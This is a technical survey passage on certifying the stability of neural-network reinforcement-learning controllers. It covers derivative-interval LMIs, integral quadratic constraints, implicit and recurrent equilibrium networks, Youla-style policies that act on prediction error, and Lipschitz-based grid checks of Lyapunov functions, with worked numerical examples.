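Suppose the derivative of action i with respect to state component j always lies between αᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ, and the policy outputs zero at the equilibrium x = 0. Start at the equilibrium and set the components of the state to their actual values one at a time. Let qᵢⱼ be the change in action i when component j is set. The action is the sum of these parts. By the mean value theorem, each part equals xⱼ times some slope between the two limits, so

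(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

This constraint has the same form as the slope constraint that LipSDP uses for a single neuron, but it describes the whole policy. For example, the policy tanh(x₁ − x₂) has a derivative between 0 and 1 with respect to x₁ and between −1 and 0 with respect to x₂. Starting from (0, 0), changing x₁ to 2 raises the action from 0 to 0.96, and then changing x₂ to 1 lowers it to 0.76. The two parts, 0.96 and −0.20, both satisfy their constraints. Talukder and Kumar's split of the network's output, described in the previous section, is the case where every interval runs from −L to L.

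Jin and Lavaei illustrate the benefit with a function whose outputs are tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁ and sin(x₂), where a is an unknown number between −0.1 and 0.1. The tightest single Lipschitz bound is 1. Intervals for each partial derivative also capture that the first output has a slope between −0.1 and 0.6 in x₁, and that neither output depends on the other's variable.

They also state that their constraint includes the plain Lipschitz bound as a special case. This is true if each action depends on a single observation that no other action uses, but not in general. Consider two states that each decay at rate 1, with a single action that enters both with weight 0.71. The plant's gain is 1, so the plain bound certifies every Lipschitz constant L below 1. Restricting each partial derivative to between −l and l allows the policy u = l(x₁ + x₂), which makes the loop unstable once l exceeds 0.71. This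 policy's Lipschitz constant is √2 l, so the intervals admit policies that a Lipschitz bound of l excludes. An l-Lipschitz policy satisfies both constraints, so one can use them together, each with its own multiplier.

### From the constraint to a finite gain

Let the plant be linear, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and let the action be u = π(x) + e, where e is the random exploration that reinforcement learning adds. Collect the parts qᵢⱼ in a vector q, and let W be the matrix that adds them up, so that π(x) = Wq. The certificate is a function V = xᵀPx that is never negative, a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for each interval and a number γ such that

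2xᵀP(Ax + BWq + Be) + ‖x‖² − γ²‖e‖² + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < 0

whenever x, q and e are not all zero. For fixed intervals, the unknowns P, λᵢⱼ and γ² enter linearly, so this is a linear matrix inequality. Jin and Lavaei scale the terms differently, which doesn't change which loops pass, and raise γ in steps until a solution exists. They repeat this for several sets of intervals, because the products of multipliers and limits would make a joint search nonconvex.

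The proof is a dissipation argument, which treats V as energy stored in the loop. The first term is the rate at which V changes. In the actual loop the sum over the intervals is never negative, so V changes at a rate of at most γ²‖e‖² − ‖x‖². Integrating from rest up to any time T, and using that V can't end below zero, gives

∫‖x‖² dt ≤ γ² ∫‖e‖² dt.

The gain from exploration to state is therefore at most γ. If the exploration stops, V decreases at every nonzero state and the state converges to zero.

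For the plant dx/dt = −x + u with slopes between −5 and 0.5, try V = 3x² and λ = 1. Without exploration, the rate of change of V plus the constraint term is

−3.5x² + 1.5xq − q²,

which is negative unless x and q are both zero. The same V proves a gain of 2.2. The policy u = 0.5x has a gain of 2, so no valid bound for this set of policies could be much smaller.

Jin and Lavaei assume that the plant is stable on its own and recommend stabilising it with a nominal controller first if it isn't. This assumption is necessary when the interval for every partial derivative contains zero, because the bounds then allow a policy that always outputs zero, as a Lipschitz bound does. An interval that excludes zero can certify stability even for an unstable plant. For dx/dt = x + u with policy slopes between −5 and −2, V = 2x² decreases for every allowed policy. To use this certificate, one would have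 to guarantee during training that the policy's slope never rises above −2.

### Nonlinear plants

Jin and Lavaei also allow a nonlinear, possibly uncertain term g(x) in the plant's equation. They treat g as another component in the loop and describe it with an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), a tool that Megretski and Rantzer introduced in 1997. An IQC requires the time integral of a quadratic expression in a component's input and output to be nonnegative, so the expression itself can be negative at some moments.

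A gain limit is a simple IQC, since a component with input y, output w and gain at most c satisfies

∫(c²‖y‖² − ‖w‖²) dt ≥ 0.

More informative constraints first filter the signals, for example to make use of g having a limited slope and not changing over time. Each constraint that a component satisfies enters the LMI with its own multiplier. Adding a valid constraint can only help, because the solver can set its multiplier to zero. Deriving a new IQC takes expertise, but engineers can take the common ones from a published library.

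The constraint on g must also hold for every finite time T, not only in the limit, because the proof integrates up to T. If the constraint holds only in a region of states, the proof must also show that the trajectory stays in that region.

### Policies that change while they learn

The LMI depends on the plant and the intervals but not on the network's weights. One solution P therefore applies to every policy whose partial derivatives lie within the intervals, and the inequality for V holds separately at each moment. So training can change the policy at any time and by any amount, provided the derivatives stay within the intervals.

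Checking each policy separately would not be enough, because switching between stable policies can make the loop unstable. For example, a plant might have two states that each halve at every step, with a separate action added to each. The policy u = (2x₂, 0) gives the stable two-state loop from the first section, and u = (0, 2x₁) gives its mirror image, which is also stable. If the controller alternates between them, starting with the second, the state (1, 0) becomes (4.25, 1) after two steps and (19.1, 4.5) after four. The two policies therefore have no common Lyapunov function, although each has its own.

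Kretchmar had already warned in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (2000) that testing the network after every weight update doesn't prove stability during learning. Jin and Lavaei avoid this problem by using the same V throughout.

Jin and Lavaei's guarantee requires every policy during training to output zero at the same equilibrium. For a single trained policy, shifting the coordinates achieves this. But if training keeps changing the network's biases, the equilibrium keeps moving, and the offset acts as an extra disturbance that may never die out. Jin and Lavaei also assume that the exploration noise has finite total energy, which excludes noise of constant strength over an infinite run. For such noise, the bound up to time T still shows that the average squared state is at most γ² times the average squared noise, if the loop starts at rest.

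### How much the test gives up

Jin and Lavaei prove that their LMI is also necessary for the stability of a surrogate system, though not of the original loop. In the surrogate, each part qᵢⱼ can be any function of the whole state that lies between αᵢⱼxⱼ and βᵢⱼxⱼ, and the parts needn't come from one policy with bounded derivatives. If the surrogate is stable for every such choice, the LMI has a solution. A plant for which the LMI has no solution may therefore still be stable with every policy that satisfies the derivative bounds.

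A swing shows the gap. Let its position x follow

d²x/dt² = −x − 0.2 dx/dt + u,

and let the policy see only the position, with a derivative between −3 and 0. Every fixed policy of this kind acts as an extra spring. Springs store energy and return it, while friction removes energy, so the swing always comes to rest. The surrogate also allows the force −3x while the swing moves inward and no force while it moves outward. With that force, each half-swing is 59% larger than the one before. The LMI must cover this case, so it has no solution, even though every fixed policy with these derivative limits is stable.

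The LMI's failure is correct for a policy that is still learning, because training could switch between a stiff spring and a slack one at moments that would pump the swing in the same way. Much of the conservatism in this example therefore comes from allowing arbitrary changes during learning, and a test for a single fixed policy could avoid it.

### Aircraft and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tested the method in two simulations where several controllers act on limited information. In the first, four aircraft learn to keep a set distance from one another, and each aircraft's policy receives only the distances to that aircraft's neighbours. A linear controller stabilises each aircraft's speed and angle, but the spacing between aircraft would still drift, so a second linear controller stabilises the formation before learning starts.

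The second simulation uses the IEEE 39-bus model of the New England power grid. Each generator has a policy that adjusts its mechanical power to restore frequency and phase after a disturbance, using data from only some of the other generators. A nominal controller stabilises this plant too.

The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant that the LMI could certify.

| Information about the policies | Aircraft | Power grid |
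|---|---|---|
| One Lipschitz bound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each policy receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the sign of most derivatives | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The certified constant roughly doubled in both simulations when the bounds took account of the derivatives' usual signs. The interval from −l to l was replaced with −0.1l to l for derivatives that were mostly positive, and with −l to 0.1l for those that were mostly negative. Accounting for which observations each policy receives increased the constant by half.

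They trained the policies with trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. If a network's Lipschitz constant exceeded its limit, they scaled down the weights. They also penalised large changes between successive actions. In the aircraft simulation, small networks and linear policies apparently couldn't explore effectively without these penalties.

On a typical aircraft task, five-layer networks had a cost of 41.0, compared with 58.3 for the nominal controller. On the grid, the costs were 23.9 and 50.8. The nominal controller is a weak baseline, at least for the aircraft, because it was designed mainly to stabilize the formation. The results still show that the certified policies are strong enough to be useful, unlike the small-gain policy on Takase and colleagues' aircraft model.

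Jin and Lavaei also trained grid policies with no limit on their Lipschitz constants. These performed slightly better than the limited policies at first, but after about iteration 500 their performance fell until they had lost all their gains, while their Lipschitz constants kept growing. The limited policies kept improving and behaved more steadily. This is evidence that limiting the constant helps training, but it doesn't test the certificate. Jin and Lavaei suggest that noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity to the step size may have caused the collapse, and a limit on the weights could help with both even if the stability proof were wrong.

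### Where the certificates are weak

Training enforced only the overall Lipschitz constant. Jin and Lavaei inferred the signs of the derivatives from earlier training iterations, and training did not prevent those signs from changing later. Observing a derivative at some states also doesn't bound it at others. The aircraft policies may not need the sign information, since Jin and Lavaei report that they satisfied the limit of 1.2 throughout training. The grid policies probably do need it, because their derivatives stayed within −0.1 to 1 or within −1 to 0.1, and without signs the certificate holds only for bounds up to 0.6.

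One could prove the signs of the partial derivatives from the weights. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons, each neuron adds to the derivative the product of its input weight, its output weight and a slope between 0 and 1. If the products of weights for some observation are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.05, the derivative is always between −0.05, the sum of the negative products, and 1.3, the sum of the positive ones. Training could limit these sums directly. The intervals would also have to stay fixed. For the aircraft, Jin and Lavaei propose setting them from the latest iterations, but changing the intervals requires solving the LMI again, and alternating between solutions brings back the switching problem.

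The certificate for the grid also assumes, without proof, that phase angles never differ by more than 60 degrees. It needs this limit because the slope of the nonlinear term θ − sin θ stays between 0 and 0.5 only within that range, and can reach 2 beyond it. A finite gain limits the total energy of the state but not its peak, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the angles stay in range. The function V could provide that guarantee, because it never exceeds its starting value plus γ² times the energy of the exploration. If every state with V below that level has angles in the allowed range, the trajectory can't leave that range. Jin and Lavaei don't check this condition.

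The aircraft certificate uses a nonlinear term that is ten times smaller than the printed equation implies. That equation, for each aircraft's angle θ, contains 10 sin θ. Replacing this with 10θ in the linear model leaves a remainder of 10(sin θ − θ), but the certified model contains only sin θ − θ. The paper allows this term a slope between −1 and 0 and says that this covers angles up to 90 degrees. The slope of the true remainder stays within that range only up to about 26 degrees.

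Restoring the factor of 10 would not extend the certificate to 90 degrees, because the LMI would then also have to cover the case where the sine term vanishes. In that case, the aircraft's horizontal speed minus 0.1 times its angular speed stays constant whatever the controller does, so no controller could be certified. If the computation used the printed model, the certified constants of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5 therefore apply to a much smaller range of angles than the paper claims.

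### Certificates that use the weights

The alternative is to include the trained network itself in the stability test. Kretchmar writes a tanh neuron's output as its input times a gain between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rest of the network is then linear, and the test must show that the loop is stable for every combination of neuron gains. Because the test uses the network's actual weights, it can account for two neurons cancelling each other or a large weight feeding a small one.

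To cover the changes that learning makes to the weights, Kretchmar also gives every weight a range. If the range is 10%, a weight of 2 can move between 1.8 and 2.2. As long as training keeps each weight in its range, a single stability test covers all the changes. The ranges are proportional to the weights, so a weight of zero can't move.

Kretchmar carried out this plan with two tools, μ-analysis and IQCs. μ-analysis is a standard method for testing how much uncertainty a linear loop can tolerate. The available software assumed the uncertain parts were linear and didn't change over time, which isn't true of a learning network. Kretchmar says an unstable system could pass this test, but found it a good indicator in practice. IQCs give a proof of stability for a learning network if its weights change slowly enough, but the computation took longer. In 2007, Anderson and colleagues applied IQCs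 to recurrent networks, which have memory.

These tests also require a stabilising controller alongside the network, since they have to cover the case where every neuron's gain is zero.

The method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak, which Takase and colleagues used on the pendulum, avoids this by restricting the states. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −tanh(x), the neuron's gain, tanh(x)/x, is between 0.33 and 1 while x stays between −3 and 3, so the state shrinks by at least 13% at each step. The argument holds whenever the smallest gain exceeds 0.2, which is true for starting states between about −5 and 5. This is also the true region of attraction, because at either end the policy only holds the state in place.

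When the system has several state variables, a trajectory might converge for a while and still leave the region where the limits on the gains hold. The ellipsoid of starting states that the test certifies must therefore lie inside that region, and every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid must stay in it.

### Implicit networks

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, extend weight-based certificates to controllers with loops inside the network. The vector η of neuron outputs solves

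η = φ(Wη + Uy + b),

where y is the observation and φ the activation function, and the action is Ky + Vη + d. An ordinary layered network is the case where each neuron depends only on neurons in earlier layers. With loops, the equation might have no solution or several. For common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, it has exactly one if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1.

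Their example is again the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with a controller of two neurons that feed back into each other. Their formula gives the controller a Lipschitz bound of 2.8, which can't prove the loop stable because the plant is unstable on its own. The LMI with the actual weights does prove stability. It also bounds the total discounted cost by 1.30 times the squared starting state, compared with the exact figure of 1.07.

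The certificate holds for every starting state because the neurons use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.5 instead of replacing them with zero. Each neuron's gain is therefore at least 0.5, so the network always counteracts deviations from the equilibrium. The same test would fail with ordinary ReLU neurons and no linear term Ky.

The global LMI can't certify Calafiore and El Ghaoui's strongest example in favor of a nonlinear controller. The plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), where the action u must stay between −1 and 1 and the starting state is random within the same range. A controller made of two ReLU neurons applies −1.5x, cut off at the limits. Its expected sum of squared states is 0.361, while no linear controller that respects the limits can get below 0.417, even with memory. No global certificate exists because no controller can return a state of magnitude greater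 than 2 to zero. Calafiore and El Ghaoui instead prove stability by calculating directly that every allowed starting state reaches zero within two steps.

For training, they propose a loop in which the optimiser produces a controller, which is then tested against the LMI with its weights fixed. If it fails, training continues with a penalty for violating the LMI. The final certificate doesn't depend on how the optimiser found the weights. Calafiore and El Ghaoui call the procedure heuristic because it may never produce a controller that passes. It also provides no guarantee for the controllers tried along the way.

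### Projection during training

Moving the weights back into a certified set after each update can keep every policy stable during training. This is hard because the set of weights that stabilise a plant is generally not convex. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) finds a convex subset of these weights for recurrent networks, which can use past observations to estimate parts of the state that the sensors don't measure.

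Their stability condition contains both the unknown matrix P of the Lyapunov function and its inverse Q, which makes it nonconvex. They keep Q as the unknown and replace P with a linear lower bound based on the previous solution. If Q is a single number q, this replaces 1/q with its tangent line at the previous solution. For a previous solution of q = 1, the tangent line is 2 − q, which never exceeds 1/q for positive q, so any controller that passes the new condition also passes the original one. At q = 1.5 the tangent line gives 0.5 instead of 0.67, so the new condition becomes stricter farther from the previous solution. The new condition is an LMI in the controller's weights, Q and the multipliers together.

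Each round of training adjusts the weights with a policy-gradient step to increase the expected reward, then projects them to nearby weights that satisfy the LMI. The solution provides the tangent for the next round. Gu and colleagues prove that if the first projection has a solution, all later ones do too. They need a model of the plant to build the first P, which they do with an established control design method.

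They compared this with ordinary policy gradient on six simulated tasks, including pendulums, a vehicle and the 39-bus grid, with three runs each. The projected controllers achieved higher rewards, while the ordinary ones remained unstable even after training converged. On the cart-pole, vehicle and grid tasks, the projected method reached its best performance after a single step. For those tasks, the advantage seems to come from the plant model used in the projection rather than from learning, since the ordinary method had no such model.

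Every projection also replaces P, so the certificate covers each controller while its weights stay fixed, but not a continuous run across updates. If the certified decay rate ρ is below 1, waiting long enough between updates extends the guarantee to the whole run. The theorem bounds the state's norm after k steps by √c · ρᵏ times its initial norm, where c is the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If c = 100 and ρ = 0.95, the bound falls below the initial norm after 45 steps. Updating every 45 steps, and resetting the network's memory each time, would then make the state's norm smaller at each update than at the previous one.

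The other drawback is computation time. The number of unknowns in the projection grows with the square of the network's size, and Gu and colleagues note that the solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the network's size therefore makes each projection about 64 times slower, although the trained controller takes no extra computation to run. In Jin and Lavaei's aircraft simulation, by contrast, four actions and 15 state components give at most 60 intervals, however many neurons the policies have. Their LMI also needs to be solved only once for a fixed set of intervals, but training must then keep the derivatives within those intervals.

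## Policies that act on a model's prediction error

The small-gain condition is restrictive because the policy's actions affect its own input through the plant. Much of this effect is predictable from the controller's record of its actions, and the Youla arrangement removes that part. The controller runs a model of the plant, which receives the same actions as the plant. The learned policy receives only the prediction error, which is the measured output minus the model's output. If the plant is stable and the model is exact, the loop stays stable for every policy with finite gain, however large that gain is.

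In *React to Surprises* (2025), Barbara, Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Youla and Kučera, who used it in the 1970s to describe every linear controller that stabilises a given linear plant. Chemical engineers developed a version called internal model control. In 2011, Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake brought the idea to reinforcement learning, using linear policies.

### Why the actions drop out

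Let the plant P turn a sequence of actions u into an output, and let a disturbance d add to that output, so that y = P(u) + d. The model M predicts M(u), and the prediction error is

e = y − M(u) = P(u) − M(u) + d.

If the model is exact and starts in the same state as the plant, the first two terms cancel and e = d. The learned policy Q then outputs u = Q(d). Its actions no longer affect its own input, so there is no feedback around it. If Q has gain L and the plant has gain γ,

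‖u‖ ≤ L‖d‖ and ‖y‖ ≤ (1 + γL)‖d‖.

Both are finite for every finite L. A large L can make the response large, but it can't make it infinite.

### What model error brings back

Now suppose the difference between plant and model, P(u) − M(u), has gain δ. Then

‖e‖ ≤ δ‖u‖ + ‖d‖ ≤ Lδ‖e‖ + ‖d‖,

so (1 − Lδ)‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖, and the loop has finite gain if Lδ < 1. This is the small-gain condition with the model error in place of the plant. A useless model that always predicts zero gives e = y and δ = γ, which is the original condition.

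For a plant of gain 5, a policy acting on the output must have L below 0.2. If a model matches the plant to within an error of gain 0.1, a policy acting on the prediction error can have any L below 10.

The prediction error has a small gain only if the model is very accurate. The model x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) has gain 5. If the true coefficient is 0.804, the error already has a gain of about 0.1. If it is 0.85, the error's gain is 1.67, and the policy's Lipschitz constant L must be below 0.6. That limit is exact because under the policy u = 0.6e, a constant nonzero prediction error can persist forever. If the true coefficient is 0.9, L must be below 0.2.

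### Two bounds on different maps

The limit of 0.2 applies to the map from the plant's output to the action, and the limit of 10 applies to the map from prediction error to the action. The two limits therefore don't mean that the second policy may react fifty times as strongly to the plant's output.

Consider the policy u = −0.8x, which brings the plant with coefficient 0.8 to zero in one step. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.8, so it fails the small-gain condition. With an exact model that starts at zero, the same actions come from

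u(t) = −0.8e(t) + 0.64e(t−1).

This map has a gain of 1.44, so the policy passes easily when the limit is 10.

A bound on the policy Q doesn't limit how strongly the whole controller reacts to its sensors. For example, the policy u = −e has a gain of 1, but the complete controller, which includes the model, has infinite gain from output to action. If the output were 1 once and zero from then on, the model's state would grow by 80% at every step. In the actual loop, the output responds to the actions and all signals settle.

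This policy keeps the system stable but performs poorly. From a starting state of 1, it drives the state to −1.72 before the deviation dies out, whereas with no control the state would decay. Training still has to find a policy that performs well, because stability does not ensure good performance.

### Unstable plants

A model running in parallel is no use for an unstable plant. With x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), any difference between the plant's state and the model's grows by 20% per step, whatever the policy does. The remedy is to correct the model with the measurements, which makes it an observer:

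x̂(t+1) = 1.2x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.7e(t), where e = x − x̂.

Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) plus any disturbance. The action cancels as before, but the error now dies out. The learned policy Q then adds its output to that of a nominal controller, for example u = −1.2x̂ + Q(e).

Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, prove that this works for any linear plant that a linear controller can stabilise from the available measurements. If Q is Lipschitz and contracting, meaning that the effect of its starting state decays exponentially, the closed loop is too. They also prove that every controller that gives such a closed loop corresponds to some contracting and Lipschitz Q. They build this Q from the original controller and a copy of the observer, which recovers the measurement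 from the prediction error and passes it to the controller.

When the linear model is exact, this arrangement therefore excludes none of these controllers. By contrast, a Lipschitz bound on the correction excluded most of the stabilising linear controllers in the earlier cart example.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Q usually needs memory. Even the one-step policy above uses the previous prediction error. The Youla-REN, which Wang, Manchester and their colleagues developed from 2021 on, uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) for Q. Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced this network in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). Leaving out constant offsets, it computes

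η(t) = σ(D₁₁η(t) + C₁q(t) + D₁₂e(t)),
q(t+1) = Aq(t) + B₁η(t) + B₂e(t),
u(t) = C₂q(t) + D₂₁η(t) + D₂₂e(t),

where q is the network's memory, η holds the neuron outputs and σ is the activation function. The neurons can feed one another within a time step, as in Calafiore and El Ghaoui's implicit networks.

The first equation has exactly one solution and the network is contracting for any values that training gives the free parameters. The designer can also fix a Lipschitz bound L in advance. Because the network has memory, the bound applies to whole signals. The energy of the difference between two outputs is at most L times the energy of the difference between their inputs, plus a term for different starting states.

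These guarantees come from an LMI that uses the same slope constraints on the neurons as LipSDP. The weights are constructed so that they always satisfy it. In a case with one state and no neurons, the memory follows q(t+1) = aq(t), with a = F/E. The LMI in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a tutorial, then requires the matrix with rows (2E − P, −F) and (−F, P) to be positive definite. The construction starts from any positive definite matrix and solves for P, E and F. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) gives P = 3, E = 2.5 and F = −1, so a = −0.4. Every positive definite matrix gives an a between −1 and 1, because positive definiteness requires F² < (2E − P)P, and (2E − P)P is at most E².

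For any matrix X, XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity is positive definite, so gradient descent can adjust X freely, without the projection that Gu and colleagues need after every update. Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz Q as closely as desired for bounded inputs.

Solving the equation for η at every time step can be slow in a large network, and convolutions are hard to build in. In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) avoid the first problem by making each neuron depend only on earlier ones, so the equation can be solved without iteration.

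### Results on linear plants

Wang and Manchester tested the model-error condition on a linear model of a pole balanced on a 1 kg cart. The pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 kg, while the controller's internal model used one fixed value. A robust linear controller stabilised every case. The limit on the network's gain was about 60 for a policy acting on the prediction error and about 6 for one acting directly on the state.

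The Youla-REN's cost was within 0.55% of that of the best controller designed with the mass known. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, had no gain limit and received the same prediction error; its cost was 7.7% above that controller's. A ReLU recurrent network without a limit became unstable during training. A REN with the tighter limit that acted directly on the state kept the loop stable but performed worse than the Youla-REN.

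*React to Surprises* repeats the comparison on another cart-pole, with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg and a filter in front of the network. The filter allows a stronger response at frequencies where the model error is small. Barbara and colleagues list a Lipschitz bound of 1.7 for the network acting on the prediction error and 0.15 for the one acting on the measurement. The two filters also differ in scale by a factor of 20, so the policy acting on the prediction error could respond about 230 times as strongly at any frequency. It performed nearly as well as the best fixed linear controller designed with the mass known, while the policy acting on the measurement did far worse. Removing the filter or making Q linear also worsened performance.

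The other two tasks in *React to Surprises* test whether the plant remains stable when the training objective does not require it. In one, the cost depends only on the control effort, so applying no control minimises it but leaves the nonlinear plant unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the cost well below the nominal controller's and kept the plant stable in simulation. In the other, training runs on a linear plant lasted 100 seconds. RENs acting directly on the measurements seemed to stabilise the plant during those runs but were unstable in longer tests. The Youla-RENs stayed stable and converged to a nearly optimal cost.

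The second of these tasks also shows how much can depend on the model's accuracy. Its optimal controller is a standard example of a fragile controller, because its tolerance for errors in the plant's gain becomes arbitrarily small as the noise and the cost weights grow. A policy close to that optimum is provably stable for the exact model, but a slight error in the model could make the real loop unstable.

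Barbara and colleagues say that the gain from the learned action to the prediction error is critical for guaranteeing stability. They leave finding tight bounds on this gain for complex systems, such as robots, to future work.

### Nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, the actions can affect the prediction error even if the model is exact. *React to Surprises* gives the example

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t),

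with an exact model that lacks only the unknown disturbance w. If the plant's state and the model's state are both positive, a constant disturbance of 2 drives the prediction error toward 4. If both are negative, the error tends to 1.33. The actions influence the signs of the states and so the error.

The policy in the example outputs 2.5 − 5e when that is negative and zero otherwise. Under the same constant disturbance of 2, the loop settles at x = −1.44 if the plant starts at 0 and the model at −1. If the plant starts at −1 and the model at 0, the state eventually cycles through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The closed loop is neither contracting nor Lipschitz, although the plant, model and policy are all contracting and Lipschitz.

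The loop still can't diverge. Since the slope of 0.5|x| is at most 0.5 in magnitude, the prediction error eventually stays within twice the largest disturbance, whatever the policy does. Barbara and colleagues prove this more generally. If the nominal closed loop and the observer are contracting and Lipschitz, and the observer exactly reproduces the plant when there is no disturbance, then every contracting and Lipschitz Q keeps the trajectory in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a width proportional to the disturbance.

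Full contraction holds again if the actions can't affect the prediction error, as when the controller measures the entire state and has an exact model. The prediction error is then the previous step's disturbance. Otherwise, one can limit the Lipschitz bound of Q so that its product with the gain from actions to prediction error is below one, as with model error.

In an earlier paper, *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023) prove that the closed loop is stable when there are no unknown disturbances. The effect of the starting state decays exponentially, and the response to known inputs, such as reference signals, is Lipschitz. They tested the policies on a magnetically suspended ball and a pendulum on a rotating arm. The Youla-REN had a lower cost than an LSTM acting on the measurements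 in the first task and a slightly higher one in the second. The best policies matched a nonlinear model predictive controller. Imposing a tighter Lipschitz bound on Q raised the cost.

The theorem doesn't fully cover these experiments, because the simulations add random noise to the states and measurements. The pendulum's nominal controller also switches from swinging the pendulum up to balancing it once it is within 30 degrees of vertical. The theorem requires the controller to be Lipschitz, which it isn't if its output jumps at the switch.

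### Magnitude-and-direction policies

Policies that act on prediction errors can struggle to learn simple reactions to the state. To reproduce u = −0.5x on the plant with coefficient 0.8, Q has to reconstruct the state from all past prediction errors. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, address this with magnitude-and-direction policies, which use the state directly:

u(t) = |m(t) + a(t)| · D(x(t)).

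The signal m comes from a stable network that receives the estimated disturbances, each computed as the measured state minus a one-step prediction. The signal a depends on the starting state and fades over time. D is an ordinary neural network that needs no Lipschitz bound. Its output has a norm of at most 1, so it sets the action's direction and can only reduce its size. The energy of the actions is therefore at most that of m + a, and a stable plant stays stable.

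Model error limits only the network that produces m. That network's gain, multiplied by the gain of the one-step model error and by one plus the plant's gain, must be less than one. Without a model, the policy drops m and keeps |a(t)| · D(x(t)), which is stable for any stable plant. But the starting state then sets the maximum force at every later time. If a disturbance hits the plant after a(t) has decayed, the learned policy can barely respond, and recovery depends on the plant and its nominal controller.

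Furieri and colleagues trained these policies to steer two simulated vehicles through a narrow corridor without colliding. A simple proportional controller first stabilised the vehicles. The researchers then tested the policies with the vehicles' starting areas swapped, which they had not done in training. Policies with a state-dependent direction did much better in this test than one that used only the estimated disturbances. Even the version without a model nearly matched an ordinary neural policy that had no stability guarantee. The test measured the response to new starting positions, so it gives little evidence about disturbances that arrive late in a run.

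## Lipschitz constants in Lyapunov and contraction proofs

The stability certificates so far use a Lipschitz bound to limit how strongly the policy reacts to the state. A Lipschitz constant can also extend a test at finitely many states to the states between them. Testing whether a Lyapunov function decreases from one state takes a single simulated step, even if the plant is nonlinear. A stability proof requires the decrease at infinitely many states, but a Lipschitz constant limits how much the decrease can differ between a tested state and its neighbours.

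### The condition at each grid point

Let v be the Lyapunov function and Δ(x) the change in v over one step from the state x. Suppose Δ has Lipschitz constant L_Δ and every state lies within distance τ of some grid point. Then Δ at any state exceeds its value at the nearest grid point by at most L_Δτ. If v falls by more than L_Δτ in one step from every grid point, it falls in one step from every state.

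Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, compute L_Δ from the constants of the policy, the plant and the Lyapunov function. They measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes. If the state moves by a distance d, the action changes by at most L_π d, so state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)d. The next state changes by at most L_f times that amount, where L_f is the plant's constant, and v at the next state by at most L_v times more. The value of v at the present state changes by at most L_v d. Adding the two changes in v gives

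L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

The decrease has to hold throughout a level set, the set of states where v is at most some constant c. A trajectory can't leave this set without v rising, so the set lies inside the region of attraction. As printed, the theorem requires checking only the grid points inside the level set, so a set too small to contain any would pass unchecked. A sound check also includes the grid points outside the set whose cells overlap it.

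Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with the policy u = −0.5x and v = x², for states between −1 and 1. Then L_v = 2, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.5, so the formula gives 5.6. The actual change in v over one step is −0.51x², whose slope is at most 1.02 in magnitude. The formula gives too large a value because, like the small-gain condition, it ignores that the policy pushes the state back toward zero. Here the loose constant only requires a finer grid, and the proof still succeeds away from the equilibrium, even though the plant is unstable without control.

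### What the grid costs

Suppose the states fill the cube from −1 to 1 in each variable, L_Δ is 10, and v falls by at least 0.1 at every grid point. The cells can then have a radius just under 0.01, so the grid needs about 100 points along each axis. That is 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Testing a trillion points at a million per second would take about 12 days.

In these figures, distance is the largest change in any one variable. If the constant of 10 is instead defined for the sum of the changes, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem, the corner of a six-dimensional cell is six half-widths from its centre. The cells must then be a sixth as wide, and their number rises to about 47 quadrillion.

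A small Lipschitz bound on the policy saves computation here. With L_v = L_f = 1, a policy constant of 1 gives L_Δ = 3, and a constant of 9 gives L_Δ = 11. In six dimensions, the policy with the larger constant needs about 2,400 times as many grid points for the same decrease in v. Rescaling v doesn't help, because it multiplies the decrease and L_Δ by the same factor.

### The gap at the equilibrium

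The grid test always fails close to the equilibrium, though a finer grid shrinks the region where it fails. Since v is never negative, it can't decrease by more than its current value, so the test fails at every grid point where v is at most L_Δτ, however good the policy. In the scalar example with τ = 0.001, v must decrease by more than 0.0056, and the test fails whenever |x| is below about 0.105.

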